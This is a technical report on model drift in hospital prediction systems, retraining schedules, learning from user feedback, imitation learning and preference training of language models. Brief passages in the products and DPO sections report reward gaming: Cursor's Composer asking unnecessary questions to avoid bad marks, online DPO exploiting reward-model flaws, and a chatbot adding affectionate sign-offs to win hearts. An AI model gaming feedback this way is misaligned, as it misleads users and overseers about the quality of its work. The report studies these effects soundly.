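Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *From compute to care*, describe a similar problem with CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The hospital adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, while they were testing the system without showing clinicians its predictions. They rescaled the new values before passing them to the model and did not need to retrain it. The training records also contained typing errors, such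 as a body temperature of 6,932 °C, so they capped each measurement at its 1st and 99th percentiles to limit the effect of such entries.

Changes in habit are harder to spot than a change of unit. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a hospital where anaesthetists began to record the ASA score (a rating of how ill a patient is before surgery) more often when the pandemic started, and kept doing so after the mix of operations had almost returned to normal. This matters for models that learn from which measurements are missing, such as CHARTwatch, whose features include whether staff took each measurement and how long ago.

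*Validation is not enough* (2026) classifies changes in documentation, data timing and system configuration separately, as "workflow-induced drift". The distinction is useful because this drift calls for a different remedy. If a measurement's unit changes, for example, a hospital can convert the numbers the same afternoon, whereas retraining the model would require waiting for enough new cases to accumulate.

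### How common decline is

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure the decline in accuracy across many kinds of data. The researchers combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets, which gave 128 pairs. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. For each pair, the researchers picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it and tested it on data from a later date. They repeated this many times with different dates and gaps, and divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training. They used only pairs in which the model predicted well to begin with, and only datasets in which the quantity being predicted did not change abruptly.

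Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the pairs. In some, the error grew slowly and steadily, while in others the model stayed accurate for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year before its error rose sharply, while the performance of a linear model trained on the same data hardly changed. Some models kept a low median error but became less predictable as the gap between their better and worse results widened. Others got worse and then recovered over a 365-day cycle, so a model could be less accurate at six months old than at twelve.

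Vela and colleagues give no minimum decline for a pair to count toward the 91%. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a model accurate as long as its mean squared error is less than double the original. Even a doubling makes the typical error only about 41% larger, so a forecast that used to miss by 10 minutes would miss by about 14. Whether that matters depends on how the forecast is used, and the study didn't include any decisions. The models all predicted quantities such as minutes or prices, and none issued alerts or applied a decision threshold. The pairs are also less varied than the total suggests. Airports account for 60 of the 128 and hospitals for 16, and a storm or an airline's new timetable can affect many airports at once.

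Vela and colleagues conclude that "AI aging" is separate from data drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it, since two models can age differently on the same data. That conclusion seems too strong, because a fixed model's expected loss can't change unless P(x) or P(y|x) does. One of them must have changed, even where a graph of the delays or prices looked steady. The paper's results do show that the choice of model affects how much damage a given drift does.

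### Decline and stability in hospitals

Models that predict deaths after heart surgery in Britain have slowly lost accuracy. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five models on 157,196 operations from 2012 to 2016 to predict death in hospital, then tested them on 69,891 operations from the start of 2017 to March 2019. All five got worse. The best model overall was XGBoost, a set of decision trees. Its AUC fell from 0.843 to about 0.825 over the 27 months, according to the fitted trend, which means it ordered about 18 fewer pairs correctly in every 1,000.

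The neural network lost about twice as much, and the random forest, another tree-based model, about half as much. By March 2019 the random forest had overtaken XGBoost on AUC. A hospital choosing between the two by AUC at release would have picked XGBoost, whose performance declined faster. Dong and colleagues extend the trends to 2030 and predict a clinically significant loss of benefit for the neural network but not for XGBoost. This relies on the strong assumption that a straight line fitted to 27 months of data will hold for more than a decade.

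*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was trained on intensive care patients admitted in 2008 to 2010. Of every 100 patients admitted in 2017 to 2019, about 11 had sepsis. Compared with its performance in 2008 to 2010, the model missed one more of these 11 and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

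The pandemic caused much faster changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of health-record software. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. This could be because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the total number of daily alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

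A model can become less useful as decision support without becoming less accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. But they point out that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

CHARTwatch's performance changed little over the same period. Its AUC for death or transfer to intensive care was 0.79 in silent testing, from January to May 2020, and 0.76 over its first 19 months in use. Precision for that outcome rose from 17% to 26%, but for a broader outcome that also included transfers to palliative care or a step-up unit, it fell from 31% to 27%. The developers had set the threshold to give 40% precision for the broader outcome on their validation data, so most of the drop from that level came before anyone used the system. Part of that earlier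 drop may have come from a difference in the data, since the developers excluded very short and very long stays from the validation data but not from the silent test. Once the system was in use, staff acted on its alerts, which may have changed some of the outcomes behind the later figures.

Schinkel and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping their model hidden from doctors for the whole study. The model predicts whether bacteria will grow in an emergency patient's blood sample, and it ran in the background at an Amsterdam hospital for a year from October 2021. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The average AUC was 0.78, within the range of the model's original tests, and every monthly result stayed within the limits the researchers had calculated for normal variation. But those limits were wide because there were only about 34 positive samples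 a month. The monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, so a gradual loss of a few hundredths could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some studies covering longer periods found that fixed models lost little accuracy. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all of them on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, 0.881. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide.

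One plausible reason for the difference is what the model predicts. Very low blood pressure is about as dangerous now as it was in 2008, whereas an organisation can change its procedures suddenly. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (2026) evaluates models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre pooled its staff's skills and adjusted staffing, basic models trained on earlier calls had AUCs of 0.32 to 0.38, worse than chance, while models trained on newer data reached 0.72 to 0.77. Adding information about operations to one of the old models raised its AUC to 0.715, so much of what had changed could have been included in the model's inputs.

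The reports of stability deserve some caution because the people who assessed CHARTwatch and the Amsterdam model had also developed them. Teams whose models failed have less reason to publish. Several of these studies also rely mainly on AUC, which would not reveal a loss of calibration.

### How far retraining restores accuracy

The obvious remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on recent outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that included the first wave of COVID-19.

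A statistical test triggered the retraining by comparing the model's predictions for recent patients with those for earlier ones, so it did not need data on patient outcomes. The best results came from testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time and updating the model on the previous 60 days of data when the P value was below 0.01. Because the predictions depend only on the inputs, x, this kind of trigger can respond to data drift but not to concept drift that leaves the mix of patients unchanged.

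Not every change was harmful. When two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test, the researchers detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. They put the gain over the unchanged model at 0.44 in AUC, which is hard to believe. The unchanged model would have needed an AUC of 0.56 or less, barely above chance, even if the updated one had been perfect, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main groups of diagnoses. In the same paper, training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by only 0.04. The researchers also compared many settings, apparently on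 the same 18 months of data, which tends to make the best setting look better than it is. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much.

Two Australian studies from 2026 show more clearly how much accuracy a fixed model loses. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used data from 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital. The model estimates each child's probability of admission from what the triage nurse records on arrival. The sum of the day's probabilities is a forecast of the number of beds needed, and the difference between this forecast and the true number is the bed error. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data, then simulated five years of use under ten retraining schedules. The table shows six of them.

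| Retraining | Mean AUC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

The model retrained every three years had the same AUC as the one retrained weekly, but more than twice the bed error. It ranked children by their likelihood of admission equally well, but predicted the number of admissions less accurately. The model that was never retrained got steadily worse. Its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. The hospital admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. Most of the decline followed Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave in early 2022, after which the model predicted too few admissions. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the bed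 error was 1.8.

Monthly retraining worked almost as well as weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. Computing was not much of an obstacle, though, because one round took about five minutes on the hospital's research machines.

The second study, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found less complete recovery at a general hospital in the same city. A model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 had a mean AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, slightly better than its initial 0.860, but its bed error averaged 7.4. Retraining every three or six months raised the AUC to about 0.89 and cut the bed error to between 4.0 and 4.5, with no significant difference between the two schedules. The bed error still grew over the six years, even with retraining. The researchers point out that each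 new version learned from all the earlier data, so data reflecting a recent change could remain a small part of the total. Training only on recent data would give such changes more weight but leave fewer cases to learn from.

The children's hospital sees about 187 patients a day, and chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated forecast miss by three or four beds. The lower bed errors are therefore probably averages in which some daily misses cancel out, so the bed errors should not be read as the typical miss on a single day. They still measure whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, which is the part of the error that retraining can correct.

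Conditions in both simulations were also unusually favourable. The hospital knows within hours or days whether it admitted a patient, so fresh labels are always available. Nobody acted on the predictions, so they couldn't alter the outcomes used for retraining. When predictions can alter those outcomes, retraining may do harm. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes a simulation in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.

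A lender that waits for three-year loans to finish has no labels for recent loans, however often it retrains its model. It could instead use missed payments in the first six months as the label, but the model would then predict early payment problems, and some borrowers who have these still repay in full.

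## Learning from corrections and right-or-wrong marks

The outcome of a three-year loan can take three years to know, but a loan officer can mark a recommendation as wrong within a minute of seeing it. A model that learns from these marks does not have to wait for outcomes. How much it can learn from each mark depends on what the officer can express and how many answers the model has to choose from.

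### What each kind of feedback reveals

Suppose a hospital uses a program to sort referral letters among 50 clinics, and it suggests cardiology for a letter that belongs to neurology. For simplicity, assume that the program gave each clinic an equal 2% chance of being right, and that the clerk knows the right one. The table lists four ways she could respond, from most to least informative.

| Feedback | What the clerk does | What follows |
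|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Types "neurology" | The answer is neurology |
| Preference | Sees cardiology and neurology side by side and picks neurology | Not cardiology; neurology's chance rises from 2% to 4% |
| Right-or-wrong mark | Marks cardiology as wrong | Not cardiology; every other clinic's chance rises from 2% to 2.04% |
| Override without a reason | Closes the suggestion | Cardiology is less likely, but nobody knows by how much |

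When the program has to choose among 50 clinics for each letter, a "wrong" mark still leaves 49 options, while a correction gives the right clinic. If the program only had to label each letter urgent or routine, a "wrong" mark would be as useful as a correction, because only one option would remain.

A "right" mark identifies the correct answer, however many options there are. If a program is right nine times in ten, nine in ten of its marks identify the correct answer, but it would have given most of those answers anyway. A program that is usually wrong learns little from marks, which is one reason developers train on historical data first.

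Overrides are the hardest feedback to interpret. A nurse who dismisses a deterioration alert may think the patient is fine, or she may have already called the doctor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. The assistant records a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds, so it can record one when the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone.

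Corrections take the most effort, since the clerk has to know the right clinic and spend time entering it. They also don't explicitly teach a model what makes an answer wrong, which marks can help with. GitHub, whose Copilot product suggests code edits, ran into this limit when it trained its model on examples of good edits.

### One update, with numbers

The simplest model that can learn from a mark is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of the outcome:

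ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted risk, each x is a feature and each w is its weight. An online learner adjusts the weights after every case:

new w = old w − step size × (p − y) × x

The label y is 1 if the nurse marks the alert as right and 0 if she marks it as wrong. The formula is one step of gradient descent on the log loss from the section on historical records.

Suppose a patient on the ward is receiving oxygen, a feature with the value 1, and the model predicts a risk of 0.80. The nurse marks the alert as wrong. The step size is 0.5, and to keep the example simple, only the weight for oxygen changes. It falls by 0.5 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.40. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.99, and the predicted risk falls to about 0.73.

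The nurse judged one patient, but the weight applies to every patient on oxygen.

| Patient | On oxygen | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she marked | Yes | 80% | 73% |
| A second patient | Yes | 50% | 40% |
| A third patient | Yes | 30% | 22% |
| A fourth patient | No | 50% | 50% |

The ward's alert threshold is 25%, so the third patient no longer triggers an alert, even though the nurse gave no feedback on her. If the false alarm had nothing to do with oxygen, dropping her alert is a new mistake. But the model can learn something useful only by applying what it learns from one patient to others, because the same patient rarely returns with the same readings.

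If the nurse had marked the alert as right, the weight would have risen by only 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the prediction to about 82%. One "wrong" mark at this level of risk therefore counts about as much as four "right" marks. An 80% prediction should be wrong one time in five, so if the marks keep to that ratio, the weight stays roughly where it is. In effect, the updates calibrate the model to the nurses' marks, which calibrates it to the patients' outcomes only if the nurses are right.

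The step size sets how quickly the model responds. With a step size of 0.5, five "wrong" marks in a row bring the prediction from 80% to below 50%. A larger step would let the model adapt sooner to a new treatment, but a single careless click would also distort its predictions more.

### What a regret bound promises

Learning theorists judge an online learner by its regret, which compares the learner's losses with those of the best fixed model that anyone could have picked with hindsight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the average over N rounds:

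average regret = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

θᵢ stands for the parameters the learner was using in round i, and ℓᵢ for the loss in that round. In the letter-sorting example, suppose the program misdirects 230 of its first 1,000 letters while it learns. Someone who looked back at all 1,000 answers could have found one fixed setting that misdirected 200. The total regret is 30 and the average is 0.03. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average regret goes to zero as the rounds continue.

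The guarantee holds even if the cases change unexpectedly or an opponent chooses them to cause errors. A held-out test provides no such guarantee, because it relies on future cases resembling the test cases.

But a low regret doesn't mean the program is accurate. If the best fixed setting would have misdirected 450 letters, a program that misdirects 460 has an average regret of only 0.01. Since regret is averaged over the whole period, a program can make many errors in one week and still meet its guarantee. After concept drift, the best fixed setting becomes an easier standard to match, because no single setting suits both the old and the new conditions. The loss is also measured against the feedback the program receives, so a program whose clerks are often wrong can reach zero regret by learning to agree with them.

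Right-or-wrong marks give a weaker guarantee than corrections, because after a "wrong" mark the program doesn't know how the other 49 clinics would have done and can't work out the loss of a model that would have picked one of them. When a learner chooses among M candidate models, the standard limits on total regret grow with √(N ln M) if it is shown the right answer each time, but with √(NK ln M) if it is told only whether its own choice among K options was right. With 50 clinics, the program would need about 50 times as many letters for the same guaranteed average regret, though this is a worst-case figure. To get even this guarantee, the program has to try clinics other than the one it rates best, much as the bank in the earlier example had to make some loans by lottery.

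### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Advice about treatment can change the cases a program sees later, whereas where one letter goes has no effect on the next letter. If a doctor accepts a poor suggestion at 9 a.m., the program may be advising at noon on a patient in a state that better doctors might never have let him reach. Those doctors' records contain few such patients, so a program that learned by copying those doctors is more likely to make another mistake.

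Ross and Bagnell had already worked out how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose a model copies an expert and makes a mistake in ε = 1% of the situations in the expert's records, and a task takes T = 50 decisions. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the model would average half a mistake per task. Now suppose that after one mistake the model gets every remaining decision wrong. A mistake at the first step then leads to 50 wrong decisions, one at the second step leads to 49, and so on, so the expected total is about 0.01 × (50 + 49 + … + 1), or 13. The general upper limit is T²ε, which is 25 here. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

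Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a model on what she did. Then the model performs the task while the expert records what she would have done in each situation it gets into. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new model on all the data and repeats the process, finally keeping the version that does best on validation data. In early rounds, the expert can take control some of the time, so that a very poor model doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

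With DAgger, the limit on expected extra loss grows as uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always keep that addition to the equivalent of two mistakes, the limit for 50 decisions (T) at a 1% error rate (ε) is the equivalent of one mistake.

This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε doesn't mean the same thing in both formulas. For copying, ε is the error rate in the situations the expert encountered. For DAgger, it is the error rate of the best single model across all the situations the successive versions encountered, which is probably higher. If a mistake can't be undone, as with some medical mistakes, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

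The researchers tested DAgger on two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear model learned to steer from the screen image. Copying did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and included no examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and never after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copied controller often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data included no examples of what to do right next to one.

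The benefit depends on the task. In a third test, the model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as an additional input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small because only a small part of each input depended on the model's earlier guess.

DAgger needs the most demanding kind of feedback, a correct answer for every situation, including many that arise only because the model made a mistake. A kart falling off the track in a racing game harms no one, but in a hospital the program's early errors would affect patients unless their doctors caught them.

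### When copying works better than expected

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying is better than this analysis suggests. The T² growth came from counting mistakes step by step. They instead analyse each sequence of decisions as a whole, and they train on the log loss, which most developers already use.

Their argument rests on the fact that the model and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the model or the expert is in control, and the expert's records are enough to estimate it. If R is the most that a whole sequence can be worth, the expected shortfall is at most R times that probability.

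For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, this leads to a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

M is the number of candidate models and n is the number of expert sequences in the data. With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and R = 1, about 850 sequences guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.1. The formula doesn't include sequence length, so the guarantee is the same however many decisions each sequence contains.

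The result holds only if one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly and the value of a whole sequence stays within a fixed range. The model also has to use the same parameters at every step, or M will grow very quickly with the length. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall of the model that copied the expert did not grow with the length of the task. The results for generating text were less clear.

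In decision support, the first condition will often fail. A nurse on the ward can see that a patient is confused, but the model doesn't have that information, so no setting of its parameters can reproduce what she does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a driver at a junction who understands hand gestures that a robot cannot recognise. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) summarises several results of this kind, in which interaction avoids problems that learning from fixed records cannot.

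Copying can also fail when the decision is a quantity, such as a drug dose, instead of a choice from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system being controlled is stable. Expert data that cover a wide range of situations can prevent this.

Experts also make slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Block, with the earlier paper, studies an expert who acts at random in a fixed share of decisions. The aim is to match what she would achieve without the slips. If that share is 10%, a record of 50 decisions has about a one in 190 chance of containing no slip, and a record of 100 decisions has about a one in 38,000 chance. The paper proves that the number of records needed for copying also grows exponentially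 with the number of decisions in each. If the model acts and the expert comments on each of its decisions, the number of rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of decisions.

In tests on modular arithmetic and school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues found that their interactive method did much better than copying the expert when her answers were noisy, and about as well when they were not. Their main proofs assume that the developer knows how often the expert slips and what her slips look like. This is unrealistic, though the researchers extend part of the result to unknown slips. The slips are also random, and if an expert instead makes the same mistake every time, asking her more often will only reinforce it.

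This matters little for a decision that stands alone, such as a single loan, because errors can't compound. With T = 1, T²ε and Tε are equal. Feedback on the system's own outputs can still help by showing how the model is doing on current applicants.

### Training language models on preferences

A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer is a long sequence of decisions. Developers train the model to copy good answers. They also train it on people's preferences, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

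In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It learns from people's comparisons, under the assumption that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

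Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on research agents, sets out the method. Let Δ be the log of an answer's probability under the current model minus the log of its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(β × (Δ preferred − Δ rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how strongly the preferences count. Before training, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41.

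The original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset of answer pairs, so as training changes the model, it may no longer give answers like those in the dataset. An online version collects new comparisons of answers written by the current model. The choice between historical data and ongoing feedback therefore also arises within the training of a single model.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same loss function on four public datasets. They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point and how often a separate judge model preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference model. When models had moved the same distance, online training usually gave better answers, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. With both methods, answers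 improved at first and then got worse as the models over-fitted their imperfect training signal.

The "online" training in this study used a preference model, not new human feedback, to compare the new answers. That model had learned from the same human comparisons that the offline method used, so the online method had no additional information about what people want, which makes the result more surprising. Tang and colleagues tried several explanations, but neither the variety nor the quality of the offline answers could account for the gap. Offline training produced models that were better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. Building the fixed dataset from answers close to those of the starting model did help. The study's models were not state of the art even in 2024, so its main value now is its careful design.

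Later work has mostly refined this finding. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with large enough batches, online DPO can need far fewer comparisons than any method that samples only from the starting model. As the model improves, it produces good answers more often, so more of the comparisons are useful. Developers can also choose a point between fully online training and training on a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that refreshes the copy of the model that writes the answers every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1, and larger values bring it closer to using a fixed dataset.

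But how much fresh answers help depends on the quality of the judge that compares them. In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models in several languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline on the paper's measure within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. Both used the same external reward model. The paper attributes the difference to the model repeatedly finding and exploiting whatever the reward model overrates during online training, whereas a fixed dataset uses the reward model's scores only once. Online training is also expensive, so *OffSeeker* builds a fixed set of about 21,000 pairs instead.

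These experiments show that training on a model's current outputs helps if the judge is good. Because software did the judging, they provide little evidence of how well the method works when the feedback comes from people who are busy with something else.

### An experiment with people giving the marks

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes one of the early experiments in which a system repeatedly learned from its users. A person and a program play a 3D game in which they collect matching sets of cards. The person leads by typing instructions, and the program follows them by moving forwards or backwards, turning left or right, or stopping. At any time while the program moves, the person can press a button for "good" or "bad".

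The program started by copying 8,790 instructions that human players had carried out. After each round of a few hundred games, the researchers trained a new version from scratch on all the data so far, so this is retraining rather than online learning as this report uses the terms.

To turn button presses into labels, the researchers subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time, then assigned the press to the action under way at that moment. People don't press a button for every action, so only 63% of actions received a label this way. The researchers then gave each unlabelled action the label of the next labelled one, up to eight steps later, which raised the share to 82%. About 7% of the labels were wrong, whether or not the gaps were filled this way.

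Training then made the program more likely to repeat actions marked "good" and less likely to repeat those marked "bad". An older example counted for less if the current model had become less likely to take the same action. If it was half as likely, the example counted half as much. The program had only five possible actions, so a "bad" mark left four alternatives, and finding the right one was much easier than it would be when sorting letters among 50 clinics.

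Over 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the program carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Most of the gain came in the first six rounds. Workers from the same pool as the players judged a sample of the completed instructions from replays. Leaders could cut an instruction short when the program was going badly wrong, and the researchers counted every interrupted instruction as a failure, so the measure depended partly on the leaders' reactions.

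Some of the improvement could have come from players learning to give instructions that the program could follow. The researchers checked this by running the first and last versions side by side and randomly assigning players to one without telling them which. The first version now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so the players' adaptation explains roughly a fifth of the gain and the program's learning explains the rest. Without this check, which few studies of deployed systems include, the benefit of feedback would have looked larger than it was.

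A second experiment compared five versions of the method over five rounds. After the same number of games, learning from marks worked about as well as learning from additional human demonstrations, which are much more expensive to collect. Throwing away the negative marks slowed the learning: accuracy in the fourth round was 76.8% without them and 81.0% with them. A version that started with a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players had to use it while it was still bad, and they rated only 2% of their first-round games with it positively.

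Conditions for feedback were unusually good. The players were paid workers who had passed a quiz, and they wanted the program to improve because it was on their team. They could also see at once whether it had picked up the right card, whereas a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay.

### Adapting the help to the person

A system can also learn how to present its advice. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues studied this at Harvard with more than 1,000 participants. People chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients, and for each patient the system picked one of four types of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and help only on request.

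In a first study, 142 people received randomly chosen types of help. The researchers used these data to learn policies, or rules that pick the type of help from factors such as the AI's uncertainty and the person's "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy demanding thought. One policy aimed for correct decisions and another for learning, measured by how well people answered questions afterwards. The researchers then tested the policies on 316 new people and again on 964.

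In both experiments, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than with the other kinds of support, including the usual recommendation with an explanation. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases the person and the system together did better than either alone. The learning policy improved learning more than the accuracy policy did only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

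The policies did not change during the two tests, although Harvard SEAS describes the method as learning from "continuous feedback". They adapted to each person only by applying a fixed rule to new data. The study is therefore evidence for learning once from past data about how people respond to advice. Buçinca and colleagues chose this approach partly because an online learner has to try things out on real users, which can be risky and expensive. Random assignment in the first study also gave them results for every type of help, so they avoided the selective labels that ordinary records would have contained.

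The participants solved an online exercise with known right answers, and nobody's health depended on the result. A clinic that wanted such a policy for its own doctors would need to know which of their past decisions were correct.

### Products that learn from their users

Since 2025, companies have published figures for products, mostly coding assistants, that retrain on users' responses. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or ignores it. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company releases new versions frequently throughout the day and trains on users' reactions.

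C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version, dated 12 September 2025, that made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one. According to Cursor, its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and most of the benefit would have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. That is a worthwhile improvement, and a similar one would also help in a hospital ward with too many false alarms, but it is not evidence that the suggestions themselves got better.

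In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Cursor can produce a new version every five hours. The company reported that with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time, according to a summary by daily.dev, a site for developers. The model also learned to avoid bad marks without doing better work, for example by asking unnecessary questions to put off a risky edit.

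Which user response a system is trained on matters as much as the amount of data. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company began to optimise for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep as well, and reports a 20% increase in that measure. Keeping code in the final program is closer to an outcome than accepting a suggestion is, though programmers also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

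*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on one of the weakest signals, a heart that users can add to a message. The researchers labelled a million responses 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not, and trained a classifier to predict hearts. The classifier served as one of three reward models, alongside models for helpfulness and safety. Users add hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a label of 0 is little evidence that a response was wrong. The classifier's outputs are useful for ranking responses, but they are not calibrated probabilities, because the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%.

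The classifier ranked chatbot versions well. Across ten earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured among real users. The researchers then trained three new versions and randomly assigned users to them. Giving hearts a small weight increased them by 9.7%, and tripling that weight increased them by 28%. But helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Some models trained too heavily on hearts added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

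One mark per thousand messages is enough for a chatbot with Meta's traffic. If nurses marked alerts at the same rate, the invented ward, which gets 140 alerts a month, would collect about two marks a year. A hospital would have to ask its staff for feedback and pay for the time they spend giving it.

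## When the system's advice changes the data it learns from

In the two Perth simulations, retraining on recent outcomes kept the forecasts fairly accurate, but nobody was acting on those forecasts. When people do act, a patient who recovers because a nurse answered an alert is recorded as one who didn't deteriorate. A model that learns from those records will underestimate the risk to similar patients.

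### When alerts work

The invented ward's model flags 140 patients a month, of whom 70 would deteriorate if nobody responded. Suppose the nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of those deteriorations.

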